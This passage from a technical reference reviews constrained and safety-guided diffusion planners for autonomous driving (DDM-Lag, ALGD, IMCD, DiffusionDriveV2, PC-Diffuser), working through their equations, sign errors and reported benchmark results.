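DDM-Lag rewards the car for distance covered and speed, and again at the end of the drive. Leaving the road adds 1 to the cost, and hitting a vehicle or another object adds 5. Liu and colleagues set the cost budget at 10, which allows an average of two collisions per drive without discounting. With discounting, a collision 300 steps into a drive adds only 0.25, so the budget would allow about 40 of them. The cost estimate that trains the policy uses discounting, but the rule that updates λ adds up costs without it, so the same budget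 means different things in these two parts of the system.

### Imitation, value and cost in one loss

Training minimises a loss with three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}}(\theta)\;-\;w\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\;+\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_C(s,a)-d\big].$$

The imitation term is the usual denoising loss on recorded actions. In the value term, a second network $Q$ estimates the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$, and the fixed weight $w$ sets how strongly training favors high-value actions. In the cost term, a third network $Q_C$ estimates the total future cost. Training generates an action through all five denoising steps and passes the gradients of $Q$ and $Q_C$ back through them.

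Most of the training data came from another driving agent, which Liu and colleagues trained using soft actor-critic, a common reinforcement-learning method, with a separate Lagrange multiplier. They recorded 10,000 of the agent's drives for each combination of road layout and traffic density. The April 2024 version of the paper adds that human experts also contributed data, but does not specify how much.

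A careful teacher's data contain few crashes, so the cost network has few examples of the actions whose costs matter most. The expectation in the cost term also includes actions that the new policy proposes, which may differ from any in the data. Cheng and colleagues note that learning from data gathered by a different policy increases the bias and variance of cost estimates. If $Q_C$ underestimates the cost of an unfamiliar swerve, the loss will favour that swerve however well the multiplier works.

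### The sign of the dual update

The Lagrangian for this problem is

$$L(\theta,\lambda)=J_R(\pi_\theta)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi_\theta)-d\big).$$

The solution is a saddle point, where $L$ is as large as possible over the policy's parameters $\theta$ and as small as possible over $\lambda\ge 0$. When cost exceeds the budget, $L$ falls as $\lambda$ rises, so the minimisation must push $\lambda$ up. The correct dual update is therefore

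$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(J_C-d)\big),$$

which is also the form in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025).

The April 2024 version of DDM-Lag begins its derivation correctly but mistakenly prints a minus sign before $\eta$ in the last line. If a policy has a cost of 30 against a budget of 10, with $\lambda=0.75$ and $\eta=0.01$, the correct rule raises $\lambda$ to 0.95 and then 1.15 in the first two updates. The printed rule lowers it to 0.55, 0.35, 0.15 and then zero, so the safety term disappears while the policy is still unsafe. For a policy that stays under its budget, the printed rule would raise $\lambda$ indefinitely.

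Two more signs are wrong in the same version. The final policy loss subtracts the cost term, which would reward dangerous actions. Liu and colleagues had correctly added the term in the January 2024 version. In the training algorithm, the policy update handles the cost correctly but increases the imitation and value losses instead of reducing them. Both errors probably come from switching between maximising a reward and minimising a loss.

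The same listing contains the rule that actually sets $\lambda$ during training, and its sign is correct. A policy trained with the wrong signs is unlikely to have produced the results that Liu and colleagues report, so the errors are probably only in the text. Anyone reimplementing the method from that version should still use the forms above. Liu and colleagues published the journal version in *IEEE Transactions on Artificial Intelligence* in 2025.

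### PID control of the multiplier

The plain dual update tends to overshoot. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) explains why in terms of control theory. Each update adds the latest violation to $\lambda$, so $\lambda$ is a running sum of past violations, which engineers call integral control. The sum reacts late because it keeps growing until the cost falls back to the limit. In one of the paper's training runs with a simulated robot, the cost and the multiplier kept oscillating, a quarter of a cycle apart.

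Their remedy is a PID controller, which adds a proportional and a derivative term to the integral one. In DDM-Lag it works as follows:

$$\Delta=J_C-d,\qquad I\leftarrow\max(0,\,I+\Delta),$$

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;K_P\,\Delta+K_I\,I+K_D\max(0,\,J_C-J_C^{\text{prev}})\big).$$

The proportional term responds to the current violation. The integral term $I$ accumulates earlier violations, and the derivative term raises $\lambda$ when the cost has risen since the last update.

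The parked-car example from the start of this reference shows the effect of the proportional term. The car prefers a clearance of $p=0.4$ metres, the limit is one metre, and the right multiplier is 1.2. If the clearance $x$ moves steadily down the gradient of $(x-p)^2+\lambda(1-x)$ while $\lambda$ adjusts, the error $y=x-1$ obeys the equation of a damped spring:

$$\ddot y+(2+K_P)\,\dot y+K_I\,y=0.$$

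With $K_I=4$ and no proportional term, the clearance rises from 0.4 metres to about 1.10, falls back below the one-metre limit to 0.98 and then settles. Adding a proportional term with $K_P=2$ damps this oscillation, so the clearance approaches one metre from below without overshooting.

Stooke and colleagues derive the general version of this result. For a constraint function $g$, the proportional term adds $K_P\nabla g\,\nabla g^{\top}$ to the matrix that damps the motion, which never weakens the damping. The quadratic penalty of an augmented Lagrangian adds a term of the same form, plus a second term, proportional to the violation and to the curvature of $g$, that can reduce the damping. The derivative term lets the controller anticipate changes in cost, but Stooke and colleagues warn that it may cause instability.

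DDM-Lag uses the gains $K_P=0.1$, $K_I=0.003$ and $K_D=0.001$. At a cost of 30, the proportional term contributes 2.0 to $\lambda$, while the integral term adds only 0.06 at the first update. Once the cost meets the budget, the proportional term is zero and only the integral term can keep $\lambda$ positive. To hold $\lambda$ at 0.75, the accumulated violation $I$ would have to reach 250, which takes 25 updates at a cost of 20. Liu and colleagues write that the plain dual update corresponds to the proportional term, but Stooke and colleagues show that a rule that keeps adding violations to $\lambda$ corresponds to the integral term.

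The practical benefit of PID control is uncertain. Stooke and colleagues report the best results at the time on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards to avoid. But *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between the PID version and a plain Lagrangian method, even after considerable tuning.

### Results in MetaDrive

Liu and colleagues trained and tested DDM-Lag in MetaDrive, a driving simulator that can build many road layouts. Their first scenario joins a straight road to a curve. The second has roundabouts, unprotected left turns and intersections without traffic lights, and the third is a longer route with several of these. Each scenario has a light-traffic and a dense-traffic version.

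The DDM-Lag paper compares its method with six others that learn from recorded data. Behaviour cloning copies the recorded actions. Diffusion Q-learning uses a diffusion policy with imitation and value terms but no cost term. Decision Transformer treats driving as a sequence to predict. The remaining three (IQL, TD3+BC and CVAE-QL) estimate future reward while staying close to the recorded actions. The table gives averages over the six settings.

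| Method | Safety cost | Mean reward | Safe running length (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDM-Lag | 1.2 | 293.7 | 1,041 |
| Decision Transformer | 23.6 | 223.2 | 798 |
| IQL | 29.7 | 243.0 | 892 |
| Behaviour cloning | 33.9 | 157.1 | 571 |
| CVAE-QL | 35.7 | 225.9 | 844 |
| TD3+BC | 41.0 | 221.7 | 814 |
| Diffusion Q-learning | 42.4 | 156.0 | 610 |

DDM-Lag had the lowest cost in every setting, from 0.72 on the simplest road in light traffic to 2.10 on the long route. Its cost was still lower after adjusting for drive length, at 1.2 per 1,000 steps compared with 33 for IQL. However, if collisions caused all of the cost, an average of 1.2 per drive would mean one vehicle collision in about four drives. Liu and colleagues do not report the number of test drives, the spread of the results or a success rate, so mean reward and safe running length are the closest measures of whether the car reaches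 its destination.

The comparison favours DDM-Lag because none of the other six methods has a cost limit. In the April version, the reward has no collision penalty either, so training gave these methods little incentive to avoid a crash beyond the reward lost when a drive went badly. The most informative comparison would have been with the soft actor-critic agent that supplied the data, since it also had a Lagrange multiplier. Liu and colleagues leave it out, so the results don't show whether the diffusion policy drives more safely than the agent whose data it learned from.

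An ablation, which removes parts of the system one at a time, should have isolated the effect of the multiplier, but Liu and colleagues report only reward. The average was 293.7 for the full system, 286.2 without the Lagrangian and 285.0 without the diffusion model. They conclude that the Lagrangian improves safety, but these figures do not measure safety. The result without the Lagrangian is also hard to reconcile with that of diffusion Q-learning, because the two average rewards differ by 130 points even though both methods are diffusion policies without a cost term.

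The low cost is puzzling because a multiplier does not push the cost far below the budget. If the cost stays under the budget, the multiplier falls to zero. At a cost of 1.2 against a budget of 10, the proportional term is $-0.88$ and the integral shrinks by 8.8 at every update, so $\lambda$ would soon be zero and the cost term would vanish from the loss. Perhaps the cost was much higher during training than in the tests. The careful teacher probably helped too, but it cannot be the whole explanation, since behaviour cloning had a cost of 33.9. The values of $\lambda$ during training might explain the low cost, but Liu and colleagues do not report them.

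In the January version, Liu and colleagues also measured how close the car came to other traffic. In the first scenario, the average minimum time to collision was 2.4 seconds for DDM-Lag, at an average speed of 12 metres per second, and 0.48 seconds for diffusion Q-learning, at 23 metres per second. Behaviour cloning averaged 2.7 seconds but drove at only 6 metres per second. At intersections they used post-encroachment time, the interval between one vehicle leaving a shared patch of road and another entering it. DDM-Lag had the tightest margin of the four methods, at 3.34. Liu and colleagues attribute the smallest margin to BCQL, but their own results show it had the largest, at 7.97.

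### What the simulator leaves out

DDM-Lag receives much cleaner information than a car on a real road. The simulator gives it the exact distance to the road edge and 240 laser-like distance readings out to 50 metres. It also provides the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, as if they all transmitted this data by radio, which few real cars do. The tests use no camera images or detection software, so they cannot expose a crash that begins with a missed or misplaced object.

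The cost function covers road edges, vehicles and other objects, but it has no separate term for pedestrians or cyclists, and none for traffic lights or giving way. The policy is trained and tested in the same three scenarios, so the results are little evidence of how it would perform on an unfamiliar kind of road. Liu and colleagues did not test DDM-Lag on nuPlan or Bench2Drive, so its results cannot be compared directly with those of Diffusion Planner.

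### Why the denoising gradient becomes unstable

Cheng and colleagues study what happens when a diffusion policy follows a Lagrangian directly. Their method, Augmented Lagrangian-Guided Diffusion (ALGD), needs no recorded expert. The policy learns by acting in a simulator, and the Lagrangian itself defines which actions should be likely:

$$\pi(a\,|\,s)\propto e^{-L(s,a,\lambda)/\beta},\qquad L(s,a,\lambda)=-Q(s,a)+\lambda\big(Q_C(s,a)-d\big).$$

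Here $L$ acts as an energy, so actions with a low value of $L$ are common and actions with a high value are rare. The temperature $\beta$ sets how sharp the preference is. Cheng and colleagues show that the ideal score for a noisy action $a_t$ is a weighted average of energy gradients. In practice they draw $N$ candidate actions $a_i$ from a normal distribution around $a_t$ and compute

$$\phi(s,a_t)\approx-\frac1\beta\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,\nabla_a L(s,a_i,\lambda),\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{-L(s,a_i,\lambda)/\beta}}{\sum_j e^{-L(s,a_j,\lambda)/\beta}}.$$

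Every denoising step therefore depends on the gradient of $L$. $Q$ and $Q_C$ are neural networks and are usually far from convex in the action, with many local maxima and minima. Early in training these mostly reflect estimation errors, but the denoising steps still follow them. An oscillating $\lambda$ makes this worse because it reshapes the whole surface of $L$.

A crate in the road makes the problem concrete. Let $a$ be how far the car steers to one side, $Q(a)=-a^2$ a preference for going straight, $Q_C(a)=e^{-a^2}$ the expected cost and 0.5 the budget. Then

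$$L(a,\lambda)=a^2+\lambda\,(e^{-a^2}-0.5).$$

For $\lambda$ below 1, the energy is lowest at $a=0$, which takes the car straight into the crate. For $\lambda$ above 1, $a=0$ becomes a local maximum with a minimum on either side. For an action of $a=0.2$ late in denoising, with $\beta=1$, the score is $-0.09$ at $\lambda=0.8$, which pulls the car back towards the crate, and $+0.06$ at $\lambda=1.2$, which pushes it away. If $\lambda$ swings between these two values during training, the network gets opposite training targets for the same situation.

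Cheng and colleagues replace $L$ with an augmented Lagrangian, which uses the effective weight $\max(0,\lambda+\rho(Q_C-d))$ in place of $\lambda$. This weight grows with the predicted violation. In the example with $\rho=2$, the score at $a=0.2$ becomes $+0.26$ for $\lambda=0.8$ and $+0.42$ for $\lambda=1.2$. Both scores now point away from the crate, so the swing in $\lambda$ changes the size of the score but not its direction.

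The quadratic term also changes the curvature of the energy, though only in part of the surface. Cheng and colleagues show that

$$\nabla_a^2 L_A=\nabla_a^2 L+\rho\,\nabla_a Q_C\nabla_a Q_C^{\top}+\mathcal{O}(|Q_C-d|).$$

The middle term can only add upward curvature, and it dominates near the budget. In the example, with $\lambda=1.2$, it raises the curvature at the edge of the permitted region from 2.5 to 3.8, so the sampler settles there more steadily. Far from the budget, the last term dominates. Directly over the crate, the curvature drops from $-0.4$ to $-2.4$, which sharpens the ridge. This helps safety because actions slide off the ridge faster, but it leaves two separate valleys. A diffusion policy can represent both valleys, unlike the many reinforcement learning policies that output a single bell curve.

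Once the policy meets its budget and $\lambda$ falls to zero, DDM-Lag's loss no longer has a cost term, whereas ALGD's quadratic term still penalises any individual action whose predicted cost exceeds the budget.

Cheng and colleagues bound the divergence between the sampled policy and its target distribution, and the part of the error that comes from using $N$ candidates shrinks as $1/N$. This does not guarantee a safe action, because the target gives every action some probability, including dangerous ones, and depends on a cost estimate that may be wrong. To improve that estimate, they average several cost networks initialized with different random weights.

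### Results on robot benchmarks

Cheng and colleagues tested ALGD on Safety Gym tasks and on simulated robots with speed limits. None of the tasks involves road traffic. ALGD kept within the cost limit on every task and earned competitive rewards. On two button-pressing tasks and a running task, several other multiplier methods earned fairly high rewards but far exceeded the limit. A method that confines the policy to an estimated safe region had low costs and low rewards. The results appear mostly as training curves, which makes exact comparisons difficult.

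Cheng and colleagues tested the quadratic term without a diffusion policy by adding an augmented Lagrangian to soft actor-critic, which uses a Gaussian policy, and found no consistent improvement. They conclude that the benefit depends on combining the smoother energy with a policy flexible enough to follow it. When a diffusion policy was trained with the standard Lagrangian, $\lambda$ oscillated and the policy repeatedly violated constraints during training.

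Raising the number of candidates from 2 to 16 increased the processing time on one task only slightly, from 5.3 to 5.9 milliseconds, and made training more stable. The extra computation is needed only during training, because the finished network computes the score directly.

### Limiting the worst drives

Even if the Lagrange multiplier converges, it controls only the average cost. *Saute RL* reports the spread of costs, measured during training, over repeated runs of a task in which a simulated car drives to a goal.

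| Method | Task score | Mean cost | 90% of runs below | 99% of runs below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 2.96 | 19.9 | 52 | 68 |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 2.91 | 16.8 | 53 | 73 |
| Plain Lagrangian | 2.91 | 16.7 | 51 | 64 |
| PID Lagrangian | 2.91 | 13.7 | 48 | 83 |
| Lagrangian on the worst runs | 2.72 | 1.0 | 0 | 39 |
| Saute RL | 2.81 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

Of the three methods that limit the average cost, the PID version had the lowest mean cost, but its worst runs were worse than those of the unconstrained policy. Constrained Policy Optimization, which allows each policy update to raise the predicted cost only slightly, did little better. The last two methods limit more than the average and cut the mean cost by more than 90 per cent, with a small loss in task score.

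*Enhanced Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Chu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) presents ESAD-LEND, a driving system trained with a limit on how bad its worst runs can be. It solves this constrained problem with an augmented Lagrangian. A diffusion model is part of its world model, a network that compresses camera images into a short code and predicts how that code will change, so the policy can train on simulated drives.

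The limit applies to the conditional value at risk, the average cost over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. Chu and colleagues assume that costs follow a normal distribution, which gives

$$\Gamma=Q_C+\frac{\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha}\sqrt{V_C}\;\le\;d,$$

where $V_C$ is the variance of the cost, and $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal. With a mean cost of 1, a standard deviation of 2 and $\alpha=0.1$, $\Gamma$ is 4.5. The normal assumption suits crashes poorly, because most drives cost nothing and a few cost a lot. If 2 per cent of drives contain one collision that costs 5, the true average over the worst 1 per cent of drives is 5, but the formula gives 2.0. The policy would look much safer than it is.

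In the CARLA simulator, ESAD-LEND had a collision rate of 0.4, compared with 0.6 for Dreamer, a world-model method without safety constraints. Their driving scores were almost equal, at 91.2 and 91.7. Removing the safety mechanisms raised the collision rate to 1.3, and removing the diffusion model raised it to 1.0. Both parts appear to help, but the results are weak evidence because the reported figures are inconsistent. By the paper's definitions, the driving score cannot exceed the average infraction score, which is reported as only 0.5 (50 per cent). The time-to-collision row also repeats the collision rates exactly.

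### Budgets that change during use

A driver accepts less risk near a school than on an empty road, so a planner may need a limit that changes from street to street. With multipliers applied during sampling, the planner can adjust to each new limit. In the earlier example of the gap to the car ahead, raising the average limit from 5 to 6 metres raises the required multiplier from 0.25 to 0.5, and the sampler can search for the new value in the next plan. A network trained for the 5-metre limit has no multiplier to adjust, so it keeps producing an average gap of 5 metres until it is retrained.

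Engineers can train one network for many budgets by giving it $d$ as an input. Training then has to find a suitable multiplier for each value of $d$, because a stricter budget needs a larger multiplier. The network may interpolate well between the budgets used in training, but the method does not ensure that it will satisfy a stricter budget than those.

The amount left in the budget also changes during a drive. If the budget starts at $z_0=d$, what remains after each step is

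$$z_{k+1}=\frac{z_k-C(s_k,a_k)}{\gamma}.$$

An ordinary constrained policy does not receive the remaining budget $z$, so it drives the same way however much of the budget it has used. *Saute RL* adds $z$ to the state, which lets the policy become more cautious as the budget runs down. The policy can then limit the cost of each run instead of the average cost over many runs.

A nonzero budget makes sense for harsh braking or time spent close to the lane edge, but less sense for collisions, because a policy with 10 units left could have a collision that uses 5 and still stay within the budget. Setting the collision budget to zero prevents this but brings back the problem with clipped limits, where the multiplier rises indefinitely.

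## Training a model on the violations in its own samples

DDM-Lag applies its cost term to actions the policy generates during training, whereas many other methods measure safety on recorded trajectories with noise added. IMCD (Integration Matters for Constrained Diffusion), which Liang and colleagues published in July 2026, runs the whole sampler during training and penalises violations in the finished samples.

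### Why noisy recordings look safe

Liang and colleagues tested one trained diffusion model on recorded data with noise added, as in ordinary training, and on partly denoised samples from its own sampling, which starts from pure noise. At each noise level, the model estimated the clean sample, and the team measured how far that estimate violated the limits. Violations were similar for both sources at high noise, but at low noise they almost vanished for the recordings and persisted for the model's own samples.

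The persistent violations begin early in sampling. The first steps work from almost pure noise and can commit the plan to an unsafe course that lasts until the noise is low.

The crate example shows how large the difference can be. At $\sigma_t=0.3$, the ideal network's estimate hits the crate only if the noisy offset lies within about 2.6 centimetres of the centre. About seven in a thousand two-step runs hit the crate, and all of them pass through that band. Adding noise to recorded passes gives an offset in the band about once in eight billion tries, so a safety loss on noisy recordings would be zero throughout training. More denoising steps would shrink the difference.

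*ActSafeGuard* (2026) reports a related result for robots. The limits on the robot's position were the most extreme positions in the training data, so every demonstration stayed within them. After fine-tuning on those demonstrations, the robot-control model π0.5 still broke the limits in 16 per cent of steps when lifting a pot and 80 per cent when placing a shoe.

Traffic results in *Improved Constrained Generation by Bridging Pretrained Generative Models* (Liang, Naderiparizi and colleagues, 2026) also fit the explanation. At the motorway-style merge, the baseline had an off-road rate of 9.03 per cent, and PIDM, which adds a safety loss on noisy recordings, reduced this only to 8.52 per cent. The paper's own method, MBM++, corrects the trajectory during sampling and also trains a small added network on noisy recordings to use the correction. MPGD uses the same preset correction strength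 with no extra training. The extra training had almost no effect on violations, with an off-road rate of 3.73 per cent for MBM++ and 3.78 per cent for MPGD.

### Corrections in few denoising steps

MPGD is a form of guidance, so it changes only the sampling. Liang and colleagues tested how its results depend on the number of denoising steps, using simulated balls that bounce around a box. Each sample contains ten balls, one unit across, over 100 frames. The balls must not overlap or leave the box. MPGD met both constraints at every step count, but with few steps the motion became unrealistic.

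| Sampler | Largest move between frames | Largest change in energy |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance, 50 steps | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| MPGD, 50 steps | 0.86 | 2.97 |
| MPGD, 100 steps | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| MPGD, 150 steps | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| MPGD, 200 steps | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| True simulation | 0.28 | 0.03 |

With 50 sampling steps, a ball jumped by almost its own width between two frames to avoid a collision. With 200 steps, the sampler spread the same correction over many small changes, and the motion looked normal. Liang and colleagues left out a projection step that the original MPGD uses to keep samples realistic, so the full method might distort the motion less.

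A car's planner doesn't have time for 200 denoising steps. Diffusion Planner uses ten, and *DiffusionDrive* (2025) uses only two because many steps conflict with planning in real time. But the severe distortion appeared with the balls, not with traffic. At the merge, with 20 steps, MPGD's largest move between frames was slightly smaller than the baseline's. At a roundabout, its largest sideways move was about a third larger. In traffic, its more obvious weakness was that it left violations in place.

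### How IMCD trains the model

IMCD starts from a trained diffusion model $D$, keeps its weights fixed, and adds small trainable parts with parameters $\phi$. These parts include low-rank adapters, which are small matrices that adjust the existing layers.

Each training pass starts from pure noise and runs the sampler to the end, on the same schedule of noise levels that the model will use afterwards. At every step, the frozen model estimates the clean trajectory $\hat x=D(x,t)$, and the software computes the gradient of the clipped constraint function $g^+=\max(0,g)$ at that estimate. The network receives this gradient as an extra input, and the sampler also subtracts it from the score:

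$$s^{\Omega}(x,t)=s_\phi(x,t)-\gamma_\phi(x,t)\,\nabla g^+(\hat x),\qquad \gamma_\phi(x,t)=\alpha_\phi(x,t)\,t^{\,\beta_\phi(x,t)}.$$

Here $t$ is the standard deviation of the noise. A small network outputs $\alpha_\phi\ge 0$ and $\beta_\phi<-1$, so the guidance strength depends on the current sample and grows as the noise disappears. MBM++ uses a preset strength proportional to $1/t^2$, with a constant that has to be found by search. In traffic, the ratio of the learned strength to this preset strength was greatest at intermediate noise levels.

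Liang and colleagues' formula for the network's output has a plus sign before the correction, which would push samples further over the limit. Their score formula has the correct minus sign.

The loss has two terms:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{data}}+\kappa\,\mathcal L_{\text{viol}},\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{viol}}=\mathbb E\big[g^+(\tilde x_0)\big],$$

where $\tilde x_0$ is the finished sample. The data term is the ordinary denoising loss on noisy recordings, which keeps the samples realistic. The gradient of the violation term passes back through every denoising step, so training can change an early step that caused a late violation. Some other fine-tuning methods keep the new model close to the original one instead. Liang and colleagues avoid this because the original model breaks the limits too.

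To isolate the effect of running the sampler, Liang and colleagues trained a version of IMCD on noisy recordings. With the bouncing balls, this version left overlaps in 2.83 per cent of frames, compared with 0.01 per cent for IMCD and 39.82 per cent for the original model. IMCD used 50 steps, and its largest move between frames was 0.34, close to that of the true simulation.

*Let It Go or Learn to Self-Correct* (2026) describes a simpler way to train on a model's mistakes. The model estimates a clean sample from a noisy recording, and that imperfect estimate is used to make a second noisy sample, from which the model learns to recover the original recording. This does not require computing gradients through a full sampling run, but the process still starts from a recording rather than from pure noise.

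Liang and colleagues also prove that, as the noise goes to zero, the guided distribution gives probability only to samples within the limits. The proof treats $\gamma_\phi$ as constant in $x$, although the network's output depends on $x$. It also assumes the noise reaches zero, while the traffic sampler stops just above zero after 20 steps. The result does not guarantee that any particular sample is safe.

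### The weight κ and a Lagrange multiplier

IMCD sets the weight $\kappa$ automatically for each batch of training examples:

$$\kappa=\frac{\mathcal L_{\text{data}}}{\mathcal L_{\text{viol}}+10^{-5}}.$$

Training treats $\kappa$ as a constant when it computes gradients. The update therefore follows

$$\nabla\mathcal L_{\text{data}}+\kappa\nabla\mathcal L_{\text{viol}}=\mathcal L_{\text{data}}\,\nabla\big[\log\mathcal L_{\text{data}}+\log(\mathcal L_{\text{viol}}+10^{-5})\big].$$

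Training favours a change that raises the data loss by 1 per cent if it also cuts violations by more than 1 per cent. This holds whether violations are common or rare, unless they are already tiny.

$\kappa$ behaves in almost the opposite way to a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$. Suppose the data loss is 0.1 and the average violation is 0.01, so $\kappa$ is about 10. If violations grow tenfold, $\kappa$ falls to about 1, whereas a dual update would raise $\lambda$ faster. If violations halve, $\kappa$ doubles to about 20, even if the samples already meet every limit the designer cares about, whereas $\lambda$ would fall once there was slack.

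The rising weight helps when violations become rare. If one sample in 300 breaks a limit, about 95 per cent of batches of 16 contain no violation and give the violation term no gradient, so the few batches that do contain one have to count for more. But a designer cannot use $\kappa$ to set a particular violation rate, or tell from its final value how much less realistic the samples would be under a stricter limit.

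A training method can combine the model's own samples with real multipliers. The training algorithm in *Constrained Diffusion Models with Primal-Dual Inference* (2026) runs the current model from pure noise and stores the intermediate samples together with the multipliers used at the time. The network then trains on those pairs, so it learns to denoise under many different multipliers.

### The traffic experiment

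Liang and colleagues tested IMCD on the INTERACTION dataset of recorded traffic, which includes the merge. The model generated six possible futures per scene, each three seconds long, in 20 denoising steps. The rates below are the shares of futures in which one designated vehicle, the ego vehicle, left the road or hit another vehicle. The sideways move is the largest by any vehicle in a tenth of a second, averaged over scenes.

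| Location | Off-road, baseline | Off-road, IMCD | Collision, baseline | Collision, IMCD | Sideways, baseline | Sideways, IMCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German merge | 9.03% | 0.30% | 0.42% | 0.00% | 0.41 m | 0.43 m |
| German roundabout | 23.92% | 1.22% | 1.70% | 0.01% | 0.49 m | 1.06 m |
| US intersection | 1.36% | 0.05% | 1.54% | 0.00% | 0.46 m | 0.46 m |
| US roundabout | 9.32% | 0.25% | 1.37% | 0.06% | 0.47 m | 0.75 m |

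IMCD cut off-road driving by about 95 per cent or more at every location, and its predictions stayed about as accurate as the baseline's. At the merge, the best of the six predicted futures was on average 0.18 metres from the recorded path, compared with 0.20 for the baseline. But the futures became less varied. The greatest distance between their end points fell from 2.75 to 1.91 metres at the merge, and by a similar proportion at the German roundabout.

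At the roundabouts, IMCD removed violations partly by making the motion less realistic. A sideways move of 1.06 metres in a tenth of a second requires a sideways speed of more than 10 metres per second, which no ordinary car can reach. The recorded vehicles never moved more than about 0.06 metres sideways by the same measure. The constraints cover only road edges and overlaps, so training does not penalise such a slide directly, and the data term was too weak to prevent it.

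The experiment tests trajectory prediction, not closed-loop driving. The collision rate also measures collisions between vehicles within the same generated future, so the model can lower it by changing the other vehicle's trajectory, as guidance could in Diffusion Planner.

Using IMCD in a planner would also add computation, because every denoising step runs both the frozen and the fine-tuned model and computes a constraint gradient. Liang and colleagues call the increase modest and suggest training a single network to reproduce the result.

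### Reward-based fine-tuning in DiffusionDriveV2

Reward-based fine-tuning needs only a score for each finished plan, so it can use any rule that a simulator can check, whereas IMCD needs a constraint function with a gradient. *DiffusionDriveV2* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies reward-based fine-tuning to DiffusionDrive, a planner that takes two denoising steps, starting from noisy versions of template trajectories called anchors. Each anchor represents an intention, such as turning left or going straight. Imitation training corrects only the anchor nearest to the human's path, so plans from the other anchors often collide.

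Zou and colleagues draw a group of plans from each anchor and give each plan $i$ a reward $r_i$. They then compute its advantage, which is how much better it is than its group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Training makes plans with a positive advantage more likely. Comparing plans only within the same anchor keeps the planner from losing left turns because going straight usually scores better. But if every plan from an anchor collides, the best of them still has a positive advantage. Zou and colleagues therefore set the advantage to $-1$ for any collision and set all other negative advantages to zero. An imitation loss with a weight of 0.1 keeps the plans close to human driving, much like IMCD's data term.

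The collision penalty is a fixed weight rather than a multiplier that rises if collisions persist. It equals the bonus for a plan one standard deviation better than its group.

A separate network, the selector, chooses which of the 20 plans to drive. Zou and colleagues also tested the original planner with their new selector, which separates the selector's effect from that of the reward training. All scores are from the first version of NAVSIM.

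| | DiffusionDrive | With the new selector | DiffusionDriveV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 88.1 | 89.1 | 91.2 |
| Collision term | 98.2 | 97.2 | 98.3 |
| Road-boundary term | 96.2 | 97.0 | 97.9 |
| Progress | 82.2 | 86.8 | 87.5 |

The selector accounts for about a third of the gain. Most of the rest comes from fewer collisions and road departures than the original planner had with the same selector. However, the collision term hardly changed compared with the original planner using its own selector. The plans the selector did not choose improved more. The score over the ten best plans in each scene rose from 75.3 to 84.4, so a mistake by the selector should be less dangerous. DiffusionDriveV2 scored 85.5 on NAVSIM's second version. Zou and colleagues call these tests closed-loop, although NAVSIM is not fully closed-loop.

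The score also misses some side effects. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, compared the released models and found a similar gain, from 0.881 to 0.909, on the first version's score. When they rescored the same plans with the second version's formula, the gain was 0.003, too small to distinguish from chance. The sum of abrupt heading changes in a plan tripled, and the largest gap between the planned and simulated path grew from 0.58 to 1.24 metres. Smoothing the plans removed about 70 per cent of the heading changes but changed the score by less than 0.01, so the reward did little to encourage smooth driving.

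Training with a whole-plan reward can also make closed-loop driving worse. *Beyond the Benchmark* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned another diffusion planner, SimWAM, and tested it in 90 four-second events, with a video model generating the camera view. The original planner had failed half of these events in open loop. After imitation training on local driving, the planner succeeded in 84.4 per cent of events and had at-fault collisions in 7.8 per cent. Further training with a whole-plan reward raised its open-loop score from 0.784 to 0.809, but success fell to 78.1 per cent and at-fault collisions rose to 12.2 per cent. Success fell by only about six events, so chance may explain part of the drop.

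The researchers traced the problem to the start of each plan, the only part the car drives before replanning. The fine-tuned planner began about 0.7 metres per second too fast, and each new plan repeated the error. The reward was barely sensitive to this error, since speeding up the start of a recorded human drive by one metre per second changed the score by less than 0.001.

IMCD trains on the states that arise over successive denoising steps, and the remedy applied the same idea from one moment of driving to the next. During training, the researchers let the car's position and speed follow from its own earlier plans, and they rewarded both the resulting path and speed changes within the human range. Success rose to 95.2 per cent, and collisions fell to 1.9 per cent. Other road users replayed their recorded movements throughout. When the team repeated the training on NAVSIM data, the whole-plan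 reward raised closed-loop success slightly, from 88.3 to 89.6 per cent, so it did not hurt performance in every setting.

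## PC-Diffuser and its speed filter

Training against violations makes unsafe plans rarer but does not constrain any individual plan. PC-Diffuser, which Ku and Lyu published in March 2026, tries to constrain each plan without retraining the network, by adding a check to every denoising step of Diffusion Planner. Wherever the plan would bring the car towards another vehicle too quickly, the check lowers the planned speed and leaves the steering unchanged. A control barrier function, a standard tool of control theory, defines "too quickly".

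### How a barrier function limits an approach

Control theorists describe a vehicle by a state $x$, such as its position, heading and speed, which changes over time as

$$\dot x=f(x)+g(x)\,u .$$

Here $u$ is the control input (steering and acceleration), $f$ is the change that happens without any input, and $g$ describes the effect of the input. A safety margin $h(x)$ is positive in safe states and zero at the limit. It is a control barrier function if every safe state has at least one available input that satisfies

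$$\nabla h(x)^{\top}\big(f(x)+g(x)\,u\big)\ \ge\ -\alpha\,h(x).$$

The left side is the rate at which the margin changes. The constant $\alpha$, measured per second, limits how fast the margin may shrink. The general definition allows any increasing function of $h$ that is zero at $h=0$. If the condition always holds, the margin after $t$ seconds is at least $h(0)e^{-\alpha t}$, so it never reaches zero. Zhang and colleagues use the same rule for fixed time steps. With $\alpha$ at 1 per second, the margin can lose up to a tenth of its size in each 0.1-second step.

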